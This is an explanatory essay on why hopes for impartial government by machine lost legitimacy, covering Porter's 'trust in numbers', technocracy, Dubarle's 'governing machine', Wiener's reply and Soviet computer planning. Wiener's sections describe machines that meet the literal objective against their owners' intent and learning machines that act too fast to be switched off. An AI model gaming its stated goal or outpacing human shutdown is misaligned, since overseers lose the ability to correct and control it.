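# Why Past Hopes for Impartial Government by Machine Lost Public Legitimacy

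## What impartial government by machine was supposed to offer

Impartial government by machine is the idea that a computer, working from fixed rules or calculations, could make public decisions more fairly than politicians and officials do. Scientists, planners and civil servants took up the idea from the late 1940s, and over the following decades governments on both sides of the Cold War tried parts of it. Supporters usually hoped that computers would make decisions without the favouritism and political bargaining that people dislike in government, because a computer has no relatives to favour, voters to please or career to protect. Few wanted a machine to rule outright. Most of the projects ended early or in disappointment, and the idea lost much of whatever legitimacy it had. Legitimacy is an institution's accepted right to make binding decisions, which is separate from the quality of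 those decisions.

The proposals gave computers three different jobs. A computer planning an economy would take in figures on what factories can make and what people need, then work out how much each factory should produce. Soviet economists pursued this on the largest scale, and Project Cybersyn in Chile (1971–1973) was a similar but smaller effort. A computer advising officials would forecast what a new road or housing policy might do to a city, and the mayor would still decide. A computer judging individual claims would apply the law to one person's circumstances and decide whether she gets a pension. This was the purpose of the welfare expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which applied hand-written if-then rules to the facts of a case.

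An objection to one of these jobs may not apply to the others. A bad economic plan does a little harm to millions of people, hardly any of whom can identify the decision that hurt them, whereas a claimant whose pension stops knows which decision hurt her and may have a legal right to contest it. When the machine serves as an adviser, the doubt is whether the official formally in charge can realistically overrule its forecast, since he will take the blame if he does and the policy fails.

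### Why distrusted officials turn to rules and numbers

The best-known explanation for why officials would welcome a system that takes power away from them comes from the historian of science Theodore Porter. His *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials and experts bind themselves to rules and numbers when outsiders do not trust their judgement. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996) restates the argument through ordinary cases, the simplest of which is tax. If a government asked citizens to contribute their fair share, they would all plead hardship. If it appointed expert accountants to tell each person what to pay, the accountants might do a better job than the tax code, but practice would soon vary from place to place and taxpayers would suspect abuse. Countries therefore put up with rigid tax rules that fill many volumes.

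Those imaginary accountants have discretion, the lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in an individual case, and a tax code removes it. A caseworker uses discretion when she accepts a late form from a man who was in hospital, but the same freedom would let her accept one from a neighbour. This can be a problem even when officials are honest. In the interview *The Greatest Number*, Florin and Porter discuss a welfare system in which a few people award benefits according to their own sense of need. Without any ill will, these people may respond most to suffering close to them, and the system works badly for anyone they see as different. The interview does not conclude that rules alone are enough, because professionals can use discretion to temper a rule that was written without the present situation in mind.

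Porter's fullest example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams, other flood defences and waterways. The members of the congressional committees that oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and did not examine its calculations closely. In 1936 a flood control act required the Corps to find that the benefits of any flood-control project exceeded its costs before the project could go ahead. Electricity companies and railways, which regarded public dams and canals as unfair competition, sent people to the hearings to attack the figures. They asked how the Corps had sampled, how it had forecast freight and what interest rate it had assumed. They won few of these disputes, but they made it very difficult for the Corps to defend a decision by appealing to its own judgement.

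The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive assigned the project according to whether irrigation or flood control would bring the greater benefit, but the agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open conflict lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods of measurement, applied by academic economists, came to look like the only way to prevent another such dispute.

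Historians use the term "mechanical objectivity" for the ideal of following fixed rules or numbers so that the decision-maker's personal judgement appears to play no part. Porter partly agrees with critics on the left, who have often seen cost-benefit analysis as a seizure of power by experts, but he thinks this view misses how vulnerable the experts were. They had "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", and people accepted economists' numbers because they assumed the economists had added no judgement of their own.

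The Kings River dispute is a reason to doubt that the computer is the natural end of this development, even though it will apply a rule ten million times without bending it. Both agencies calculated, but their calculations settled nothing until somebody with authority imposed a common definition of a benefit. The distrust the Corps had to overcome came from congressmen, companies and competing bureaus. The general public hardly figures in the story, so arithmetic that settled disputes between agencies may have meant little to a farmer downstream. Porter also thinks the demand for impersonal rules grew strongest in America, where experts could not rely on the standing of an old governing class as many in Europe could. His account probably explains American systems analysts better than it explains Soviet planners.

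### What "neutral" can mean

Supporters of computers in government often called them neutral, but the word has several meanings, which confused later disputes. It can mean that nobody gets a personal favour, that the same rule applies to everyone, or that the goal itself involves no disputed values, which is a much stronger claim.

Suppose a town pays £200 towards winter heating to every household with an income below £15,000. A computer reads the incomes from tax records and sends out the money, so no clerk can slip a payment to a friend, and every household faces the same limit. A pensioner living alone on £14,000 gets the £200, but a couple with three children and an income of £16,000 do not, although they have only £3,200 a head. If the town set the limit at £5,000 a head instead, the family would qualify and the pensioner would lose out. She could fairly object that a house costs much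 the same to heat whether one person lives in it or five. Neither version of the rule contains a mistake. They reflect different views of who needs help, so more computing power will not help the town choose between them.

The same thing happens when a program pursues a goal instead of applying a limit. Its objective function is the quantity that programmers tell it to maximise or minimise. Suppose a town has £10,000 to spend and wants to lift as many households as it can to a poverty line of £12,000. If ten households have £11,000 each, the program will give each of them £1,000. A household on £2,000 gets nothing, because lifting it to the line would use up the whole fund. If the instruction is instead to bring the poorest household up to the line first, that household gets everything and the other ten get nothing. Somebody has to choose the instruction, but once it is written into a program,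 people can easily mistake it for a technical detail.

A machine could therefore be neutral in the demanding sense only where people already agree about the goal. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued much the same in a 1958 Oxford lecture, which Kafka quotes in *The Administration of Things*. Once people agree on ends, Berlin said, the remaining questions are technical ones that "experts or machines" can settle. He associated that degree of agreement with the Garden of Eden and with the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon.

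### The idea before the computer

Saint-Simon's followers in nineteenth-century France hoped to replace the government of persons with the administration of things. Kafka traces the formula to an 1822 essay by Saint-Simon's disciple Auguste Comte, who wanted to end all arbitrary power, including a people's power over itself. Scientists would discover the laws by which societies develop, industrialists would rebuild institutions to fit those laws, and nobody would have to impose their will on anybody else. Friedrich Engels gave the formula a socialist meaning in 1878, when he wrote that the state would wither after social classes ended, leaving only production to manage. Engels did not reserve that work for experts, and the early Bolsheviks who repeated his version expected all working people to take turns at it. Stalin set the formula aside in 1939, arguing that a country surrounded by capitalist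 enemies still needed an army, punitive organs and an intelligence service.

The American version, technocracy, involved more engineers. Technocracy is rule by technical experts or technical methods in place of elected politicians or bargaining, and a movement of that name became a craze in the winter of 1932–33, near the bottom of the Depression. Its leader, Howard Scott, ran a committee, supported by Columbia University, that set out to chart North America's energy consumption. Scott held that the price system wasted much of what modern machinery could produce, and that no political method of reaching decisions suited an industrial continent. The movement proposed to replace money with energy certificates, issued in equal numbers to everyone, and to price goods by the energy used to make them. Time's *Science Technocrat* describes Scott going from one dinner and drawing room to another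 among bankers and tycoons. The New York Times ran more than a hundred articles touching on the movement in three months. Then, in January 1933, Scott gave a rambling address on national radio, an influential engineers' council denounced the movement as a hoax, and the newspapers turned against him.

Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, argues that the movement declined because the Technocrats failed to work out a political philosophy that could reconcile an aristocracy of engineers with democracy. The public may not have been that interested in political philosophy. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* describes Scott's engineering credentials as "decidedly shaky", and his committee soon split into rival groups. Either problem could have ruined even a movement with an excellent theory of democracy. Still, Akin is right that the programme had a gap.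 The Technocrats said very little about why anyone should accept engineers having power, despite saying a good deal about what engineers could do with it.

### What makes people accept a decision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if people believe it has a right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power is justified, whatever people believe. A history of public acceptance deals mostly with the descriptive sense. The political theorist David Beetham takes a useful middle position, asking whether people could justify an institution by standards they already hold. On most accounts, legitimacy is also distinct from justice. Someone who thinks the voters have chosen a bad government that will pass unjust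 laws can still accept that it won the election.

Acceptance usually rests on one or more of three grounds, which Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, set out in connection with the European Union:

- People had a say. Residents vote on whether to build a swimming pool, and the losing side pays its share of the cost.
- The procedure was fair. A learner who fails a driving test will generally put up with it if the examiner marks every candidate by the same sheet.
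- The results are good. Nobody elects the engineers who run the waterworks, and hardly anybody minds as long as the water is clean.

Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. They often assume that a say and good results can make up for each other, so that people forgive a remote authority that performs well. According to Schmidt and Wood, fair procedure cannot make up for bad results or the lack of a say, but bad procedure can undermine the legitimacy gained from both. This is a problem for government by machine, which was promoted mainly for its fair procedure. Most of the proposals gave ordinary people little say, so if a system had performed badly, its impartiality would not have made it legitimate.

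Fair procedure includes having somebody answer for mistakes. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, as when a minister has to resign or an official has to explain himself in front of television cameras. The possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from merely providing information.

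This strict definition excludes things that often pass for accountability. A benefits office that publishes its formula is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the formula and act on the answer. An office that consults claimants before it designs a system has let them participate, which Bovens treats as a different good because accountability concerns conduct after the fact. Computers make accountability harder because nobody can dismiss, fine or embarrass a program. The duty to explain must therefore fall on the people who ordered, wrote or relied on it, and each of them can blame the others.

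The claim that government by machine "lost legitimacy" therefore needs testing case by case. A system can only lose legitimacy it once had, and obedience is poor evidence that it had any. A claimant can fill in the form because she needs the money without accepting the computer's right to decide. A plan that only ministries knew about had no public support to lose. A project that people liked could still stop because the machines did not work, another department wanted its budget, or soldiers took over the building.

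## 1948–1964: The first debate about a governing machine

On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper Le Monde published an article titled "Towards the governing machine". In it Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, reviewed *Cybernetics*, a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener that had come out two months earlier. Cybernetics, a word Wiener took from the Greek for "steersman", is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts Dubarle's article among the first responses to the book in the general press anywhere. Almost no machine in the world could then be called a computer, and France had none, so the debate that followed was about a machine nobody could then build.

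### Dubarle's argument

Dubarle's article, reprinted in full in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), begins with the new American calculators, which filled more than a hundred square metres. One could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled person needed two days. Dubarle grouped the calculators with other machines, some real and some merely plausible, including an anti-aircraft device that forecast a plane's position, a machine to run a postal cheque office and a chess player. All of them gathered information and worked methodically on a set problem to produce a solution, which could be a decision as well as a piece of knowledge. They could also carry out the solution.

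Dubarle then asked why a machine should not do the same for an economy or for public opinion, since both show statistical regularities. It would collect figures on production and markets, allow for average human psychology and the measures open to the government, and work out the most probable outcome. People do not behave with certainty, so the machine would have to deal in probabilities. He did not think this made the task impossible, because the anti-aircraft device could already handle a pilot who knew he was being shot at.

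A government also has to decide how to act on a forecast. For this Dubarle drew on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. He thought government resembled a game with a great many players and incomplete rules, and chess machines showed that a program could find good moves within limits. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game and the only one coordinating everyone's decisions. By playing better, and without violence, it could leave any other player to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. A steelmaker who defied the plan, for instance, might discover that the state had foreseen his move and already found his customers another supplier. Dubarle added that this gave lovers of "le meilleur des mondes", the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New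 World*, something to dream about.

Dubarle pictures the state as a player that nearly always wins. Such a state might treat all its citizens alike, but it would hardly be neutral in a dispute with one of them, so it differs considerably from the impartial machine people hoped for.

Dubarle wrote that the machine would, "perhaps fortunately", not arrive very soon. The rules of chess stay the same during play, but the rules of human affairs change as people react to the results so far. The Gallup poll had just wrongly forecast that President Harry Truman would lose the 1948 election. Dubarle could see only two ways of making such predictions stable. Most of the players could remain unaware of what a few skilled players were doing to them, and the skilled players might take steps to keep it that way. Or people could willingly leave matters to one or a few leaders, who would have arbitrary privileges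 for the sake of stability.

The second condition is close to legitimacy, and it creates a difficulty that Dubarle did not spell out. The machine would be accurate only once people had accepted the government, so the government could not easily use that accuracy to win acceptance. Stability would not make a society good, either. Dubarle feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" could rest only on deliberate injustice. The average citizen might be content, but anyone who saw clearly how the system worked would find it worse than hell.

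Still, Dubarle called the rational conduct of human affairs one of the most fascinating prospects that the new science opened up. He thought existing politicians and institutions were obviously inadequate, and that the machine might make up for this, "for good or for evil, who knows?" He suggested that the teams working on cybernetics take on a few serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

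### Feedback, and where the comparison strains

Wiener's basic idea of control, feedback, needs much less foresight than Dubarle's game-playing state. Feedback uses measurements of a system's results to correct its next action. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener gives the example of a household thermostat. It increases the flow of fuel when the room is colder than the setting and reduces it when the room is warmer, so nobody has to predict the weather. But a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature swing violently. If the radiators stay hot for half an hour after the boiler stops, the room will overheat, then cool too far while they warm up again.

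The same thing can happen in an economy. Suppose a ministry wants factories to make 100,000 pairs of shoes a month and they are making 80,000. Each month it changes their orders by the full shortfall or surplus in the latest report. If the reports are up to date, it adds 20,000 pairs and output reaches the target. If they are a month old, the first correction brings output to 100,000, but the next report still shows 80,000, so the ministry adds another 20,000. Output stays at 120,000 for two months, falls back through 100,000 to 80,000, and the cycle starts again. These swings occur even though everyone follows the rule and does the arithmetic correctly. If the ministry corrected only half the gap each month, the swings would die away.

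Wiener gave a general formula for feedback. Suppose a device turns an input X into an output AX. If the output is then multiplied by a factor λ and subtracted from the input, the whole system turns X into AX/(1 + λA). The formula breaks down when λA equals −1. At that point the correction arrives so late that it adds to the error it was meant to remove, as the ministry's second order did.

Feedback has an obvious appeal as a model of government, and the British management theorist Stafford Beer later built a whole approach to running organisations on it. But feedback only begins after somebody has chosen a goal, and much of politics is the argument over which goals to choose. A family may argue over whether to set a thermostat at 18 degrees or 21, while a government has the same kind of argument about jobs, prices, housing and defence all at once. Measuring people's work can also change how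 they do it, whereas reading a thermometer does not noticeably change the temperature of a room. A factory manager who knows that the ministry counts pairs of shoes can make them all in small sizes. Wiener similarly argued that an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market.

Wiener had rejected the social use of cybernetics before Dubarle proposed his machine. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, who attended the same conferences, had urged him to devote much of his energy to social and economic problems. According to *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006), other members of the group belonged to a movement that hoped to relieve political tensions through the human sciences, and they believed cybernetics could help. Wiener thought their hopes were false.

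His main reason was that forecasting requires a long series of figures collected under roughly constant conditions, which social statistics rarely provide. Figures for the steel industry before the Bessemer process made steel cheap are of little use for predicting what happened afterwards, and the same is true of rubber before and after the motor car. Combining figures from both periods makes the series longer but adds little usable evidence. A finance minister in 1948 had only one Great Depression to learn from, whereas the designers of an anti-aircraft predictor could study many similar flights.

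This seems a strong objection to steering a whole economy by computer, and faster machines do not overcome it, because conditions still change just as quickly. The objection is weak against Dubarle's postal cheque machine, because paying the right sum into the right account requires no forecast. Neither does checking whether a claimant has paid enough contributions to receive a pension.

Wiener thought the evidence was against the belief that free competition regulates itself, so he did not argue that governments should leave everything to the market. He expected a game with many players to produce shifting alliances and betrayals, which in business meant booms and failures. He thought that small communities kept themselves in order fairly well because people had to go on living with their neighbours, but that in large ones the rich and powerful could escape public opinion, partly by controlling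 newspapers and radio.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered Dubarle in a popular book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), which quotes the article at length, with one mistranslation. In the French text reprinted by Pièces et main d'œuvre, the machine considers the "measures" that it is possible to take, meaning policies, but Wiener's English has quantities that it is possible to measure. The English passage therefore describes a machine that only forecasts, although later passages about the state as a player make Dubarle's larger ambition clear.

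Wiener feared that a person or a small group would use the machine to increase their control over everyone else. He thought the machine was far too crude to control humanity by itself. He also feared that leaders would govern by methods "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as a machine's, whether or not they owned one. If he was right, an impartial machine is little comfort, because the people who run it can still favour some people over others.

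Wiener believed that mechanical government had already begun. Government agencies in Washington were applying game theory to military problems, and he saw signs that the Russians were doing the same with refinements of their own. He thought policy on both sides came from a mechanical technique in the hands of "a machine-like group of men", rather than from a single machine. He more or less admitted that his evidence for the Soviet half of this claim was little more than his reading of Soviet behaviour, but his broader point did not depend on it. Wiener argued that government offices, armies and corporations could all be machines of flesh and blood when they used people as cogs. According to the historian Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, the 1950 edition was blunter about this than the revision. In the 1950 edition, Wiener attacked organisations in which all the orders come from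 above and none return, an arrangement that leaves them without feedback from the people they govern, however many computers they have.

### Machines that grant the literal wish

Wiener thought his fellow Americans had plenty of "know-how" and very little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He described a prominent engineer who bought a player piano and was fascinated by its mechanism but not particularly interested in the music. He thought people with this attitude would accept a machine's decisions without asking much about the principles behind them.

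Wiener illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. A father wishes on a magic paw for £200, and his son's employer then sends him exactly that sum as compensation for the son's death in the factory's machinery. Wiener told the story in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in a chapter he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, and in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). Urbanomic's *Cultivating Intelligence* quotes him as saying that magic "grants you what you ask for, not what you should have asked ...". A machine set to play for victory will likewise pursue victory without regard for anything its owners forgot to mention.

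People can agree on an end and still write it down badly, and a machine works from the written version. Berlin's view that machines could settle the rest once people agree on ends therefore assumes too much. Suppose a council tells a program to find the cheapest way of shortening the waiting list for housing. The members all intend to provide flats, but the program could propose striking off everyone who fails to answer a letter within a week, because that costs far less.

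A machine that learned from experience would not solve this, because nothing would oblige it to make decisions its owners would accept. In the 1961 chapter Wiener cited a draughts program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. People had often assured him that such machines could always be switched off. He replied that people would first have to know that the danger point had come, and that the machines might work too fast for anyone to notice in time. His worst case was a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war from war games, and so adopted whatever the games had counted as winning.

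Officials without computers also meet targets in ways that defeat their purpose. Wiener acknowledged this when he said that the monkey's paw, a charm that grants wishes with terrible results, could be made of skin and bone. But a housing clerk can at least notice that a family has no fixed address where it can receive a letter, and keep the family on the list if the rules allow. A program can do this only if somebody has thought of such a family beforehand. Wiener thought the new machines might well help people, but only "at the cost of supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019).

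### What French engineers kept

In France, the warning did not last long among the people who worked on the machines. Triclot traces this through Louis Couffignal, who directed a computing laboratory in Paris. Couffignal toured the American projects after the war and returned convinced that their designers had taken the wrong approach. He modelled his own machine on an office of human calculators, with several stages of the work going on at once, and treated its design as a problem in the scientific organisation of labour. It had no stored program and no large memory. The project failed and ended in 1952, but the view of computing as a branch of good management survived. Couffignal later defined cybernetics as the art of making action effective, without specifying who acts or who bears the consequences.

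Triclot argues that Dubarle's machine was this calculating office enlarged to the size of a state, and that the French went on to think of computers in much the same way, as tools for the rational management of organisations, but without Dubarle's fears. The link to Couffignal is convincing, since Dubarle seems to have taken several of his examples from an article that Couffignal published in February 1948. The date also suggests that engineers like Couffignal had the idea of rational management before Dubarle attached a warning to it, and so never took up the warning in the first place.

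The language may have helped. Johnson (2014) points out in *'French' Cybernetics* that the French *contrôle* usually means checking something after the event, which is closer to accountability than to steering. French writers on cybernetics therefore also used other words, such as *commande* (giving orders) and *asservissement* (subordination).

By September 1950, when the review Esprit devoted an issue to cybernetics, the political criticism and the technical work had separated. Its editor, Albert Béguin, denounced technocrats who recognised no law except measurable efficiency, and imagined a Kafkaesque world in which the only joy was seeing everything work properly. Dubarle, writing in the same issue, was much calmer. He told readers that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. The French communist press attacked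 cybernetics as a mystification imported from the United States.

This argument took place among intellectuals and did not amount to a public rejection of government by machine. No government had yet asked anyone to obey a computer. Philosophers took up complaints like Béguin's in the 1960s. By then Dubarle was helping the French society for operational research (the mathematical study of how to run organisations) settle its terminology, and attending a seminar on the mathematics of political and strategic problems.

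## 1959–1970: Planning the Soviet economy by computer

Economists were arguing about whether a government could rationally plan a whole economy long before computers existed. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the dispute in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He accepted that people in a socialist state could still buy and sell consumer goods. But he argued that because the state would own every factory, machine and load of raw material, nobody would trade these things and they would have no meaningful prices. For example, planners might be able to build a bridge with either 1,000 tonnes of steel, or 400 tonnes of steel and far more concrete and labour. A private builder could compare the costs, but planners without prices would know only the quantities and could not tell which bridge would leave less for everything else the country could make.

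The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error. For example, it would raise the price of steel whenever factories wanted more than the mills produced, and lower it whenever steel piled up. His main opponent was another Austrian, Friedrich Hayek, who edited *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a volume of criticism that included Mises's essay. By Lange's account, Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins accepted that the right prices could in theory be found by solving thousands of simultaneous equations, but thought nobody could solve so many in practice.

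Lange returned to the subject in "The Computer and the Market" (1967), where he argued that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He compared the market to "a computing device of the preelectronic age" that corrected itself slowly, tended to overshoot, and made some people richer and others poorer with each change in prices. But he did not want to abolish it, because he thought some economic processes were too complex for any computer. Socialist countries also already sold consumer goods through a market, and planners would still have to check the computer's forecasts against it.

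This deals with the arithmetic, but Hayek had another objection, which *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes as a problem of knowledge. The figures that planners need are scattered among people who often could not write them down, and they change while the plan is running. A foreman may know that one of his lathes is accurate only until it warms up, and a faster computer in Moscow does not make him more likely to report it.

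### How linear programming works

Soviet reformers wanted to use computers for linear programming, a method published in 1939 by Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician who shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 1975. Linear programming finds the plan that makes a chosen total as large as possible without using more of any input than is available. It is called linear because it assumes that each unit of a product takes the same amount of every input, so the thousandth coat takes as much wool as the first.

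Suppose a workshop has 200 kilograms of wool and 180 hours of sewing time. A coat takes 2 kilograms and 3 hours, and a blanket takes 2 kilograms and 1 hour. The planners count a coat as 4 points and a blanket as 2. If c is the number of coats and b the number of blankets, they have to:

- maximise 4c + 2b (the objective function)
- keep 2c + 2b at or below 200 (wool)
- keep 3c + b at or below 180 (sewing time)

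Problems of this kind always have a best plan at a corner, where limits meet, so only three plans need checking. If the workshop makes only coats, it runs out of sewing time at 60 coats and earns 240 points. If it makes only blankets, it runs out of wool at 100 blankets and earns 200. If it uses up both inputs, it makes 40 coats and 60 blankets and earns 280, which is the best it can do.

The shadow price of an input is what one more unit of it would add to the total. With two more hours of sewing time and the same wool, the workshop could make 41 coats and 59 blankets, for 282 points, so an hour is worth 1 point. By the same reasoning, a kilogram of wool is worth half a point.

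The calculation produces these prices without anybody trading wool or machines, which partly answers Mises. At these prices a coat costs 4 points to make and a blanket costs 2, so both break even. McAllester (2026) derives the general rule in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*. A plan passes the test for being the best if and only if there are shadow prices at which everything in production breaks even and nothing left out of production would make a profit. In principle, planners could announce the prices and let each workshop decide what to make.

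Now suppose the planners learn that the hospitals are short of blankets, and raise a blanket from 2 points to 5.

| Plan | Points if a blanket counts 2 | Points if a blanket counts 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 coats | 240 | 240 |
| 40 coats and 60 blankets | 280 | 460 |
| 100 blankets | 200 | 500 |

The best plan is now 100 blankets and no coats. It leaves 80 hours of sewing time unused, so the shadow price of an hour falls from 1 point to 0, while that of a kilogram of wool rises from 0.5 points to 2.5. The workshop still has the same wool, machines and workers. Only the planners' view of what people need has changed, and the calculation could not have given them that view.

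Kantorovich avoided the need for weights by fixing a "given assortment" of goods, such as three blankets for every two coats, and maximizing the number of sets produced. But somebody then has to choose the assortment, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*.

A plan of this kind also leaves no room for accidents. The workshop's first plan uses every hour and every kilogram, so one broken sewing machine would make it impossible. *Input-output analysis with a sphere packing approach* (2026) tries to fix this by giving planners ranges instead of exact targets.

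### Kitov, Glushkov and the national network

In the early 1950s the Soviet press denounced cybernetics as an American pseudo-science, while Soviet military engineers built computers in secret. After Stalin died in 1953, those engineers and their colleagues gradually made the subject respectable, and the Communist Party's programme of 1961 listed it among the sciences that would help build communism. According to the historian Benjamin Peters (2012) in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, part of the appeal was that scientists fed up with political oppression liked the idea of regulating society in mathematical terms that seemed neutral. Party officials liked the promise of controlling information without Stalin's violence. The scientists hoped cybernetics would reduce political interference and the officials hoped it would make that interference more effective, so their agreement was unlikely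 to survive an actual project.

Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel who specialised in military computing, proposed a national computer network in 1959. In *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the historian Slava Gerovitch describes a plan for a chain of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in war and work on economic problems in peacetime, when they would otherwise have little to do. Peters (2009), in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, thinks Kitov was probably the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use. The military did not want to share its machines with civilian planners, and Kitov lost his post over the proposal.

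Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962 and greatly expanded it. His All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, had three tiers: a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other major cities, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and other important workplaces. According to *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay by Peters published by CIRSD, the state would still run the economy by plan rather than market prices, but computer models would predict where supply and demand would balance, so that planners could decide faster and better. If a coal mine fell behind in March, for example, they could see at once which steelworks would run short in April. Glushkov also hoped to introduce electronic money.

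Glushkov took the plan to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. According to the New East Digital Archive, the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised him their support. Neither man attended. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, spoke against the plan. Peters suggests that he wanted the money for his own ministry and did not want the rival Central Statistical Administration to control the network. The Politburo rejected the full plan and left the ministries to introduce computers into their own industries, with no national network connecting them.

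### Why officials stopped it

The Soviet public had no part in this decision. Nobody had asked factory workers or shoppers whether they would accept a plan drawn up by computer, and the press had told them for years that computers were "machines of communism". OGAS may or may not have been popular, but officials stopped it for their own reasons.

Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames OGAS's failure on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. By contrast, ARPANET, the American military research network that went online in 1969 and later grew into the internet, had steady state subsidies and researchers who cooperated. In his words, "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". Gerovitch, in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), puts more weight on fear of losing power. He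 writes that computerised decisions threatened officials at every level, who slowed the reform through endless reviews, revisions and reorganisations until it stopped. ARPANET posed no such threat because it began as a way for research groups to share computers.

These explanations are compatible, and there is good evidence for both. In the mid-1960s, economists at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow asked the Ministry of Defence to open the network it was building to civilian use. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for, that the economists got none, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

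Cost only partly explains the refusal. Glushkov later recalled an estimate of 20 billion roubles over fifteen years. Computers were also very scarce. Baltic Worlds reports that Lithuania had nine in 1968. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was supposed to design the economy's computer system, received its first machine in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. Yet in the 1970s the government paid for computer systems all over the country. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) describes how each ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others, and used it to protect its power. The government could evidently find money for computers when they did not threaten the ministries' control.

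False reporting would have been a serious problem for OGAS if the Politburo had approved it. If a factory director admitted that he could make 1,200 tractors, his next plan would probably require 1,200, so he had good reason to report 1,000. A computer terminal would only have sent the false figure to Moscow faster. Gerovitch finds that this happened with the ministries' systems, as lower officials sent up rosy figures and shared accurate information only locally, like black-market goods. He also reports that the number of documents in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s. The second figure is hard to take literally, since it means about eight documents a day for every Soviet citizen, but a factory manager did need more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

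American officials took the project more seriously than the Politburo did. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage", and the CIA later identified 350 computer centres that might become part of a network. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, visited the Soviet Union in 1964, soon after leaving office. According to Baltic Worlds, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who sat on Wiesner's panel, thought computers might serve merely as "a mystical symbol of accuracy" in economic policy.

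### Whether a computer could have made the plan

OGAS never got far enough for the scale of the computation to stop it, though it might have done so later. Shalizi asks what would have happened if Soviet planners had been given a modern computer. The country had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, down to particular types of ball bearing, and good software in 2012 could solve a linear programme of that size in a few minutes. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a man in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in two places as two products. With only a thousand places, planners would have to choose 12 billion quantities.

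According to Shalizi, the best guarantee then available was that the number of steps would grow in proportion to the number of quantities raised to the power 3.5. A problem with a thousand times as many quantities therefore takes about 30 billion times as long, so if the smaller problem takes one second, the larger one takes about a thousand years. Planners could not avoid this by setting prices and letting factories choose the quantities, because finding the right prices is as hard as finding the right plan.

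Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years now looks too long. Theorists have since proved that some methods need computing time that grows only as about the 2.4th power of the problem's size. On his other assumptions, that would cut the time to roughly half a year, though these methods are hard to use in practice. His estimate was also for the worst case, and real economies may be easier to plan.

Defenders of computer planning had already argued that the necessary calculations are feasible. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott notes that most products need only a few hundred direct inputs out of the million or more that exist. His program begins with a random division of stocks among industries, then repeatedly moves resources from industries close to their targets to those furthest behind. He estimated that balancing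 an economy of a million products would take 10 billion to 100 billion steps, which was feasible even on the computers of the 1980s.

Shalizi (2012) replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that this only adds up the resources a plan requires, after somebody has decided what to make and how. That is a little harsh, because Cockshott's program also shares out scarce stocks. But it assumes that each product has one industry and one fixed recipe, so the choice between the steel bridge and the concrete one, which Mises thought planners could not make, never arises.

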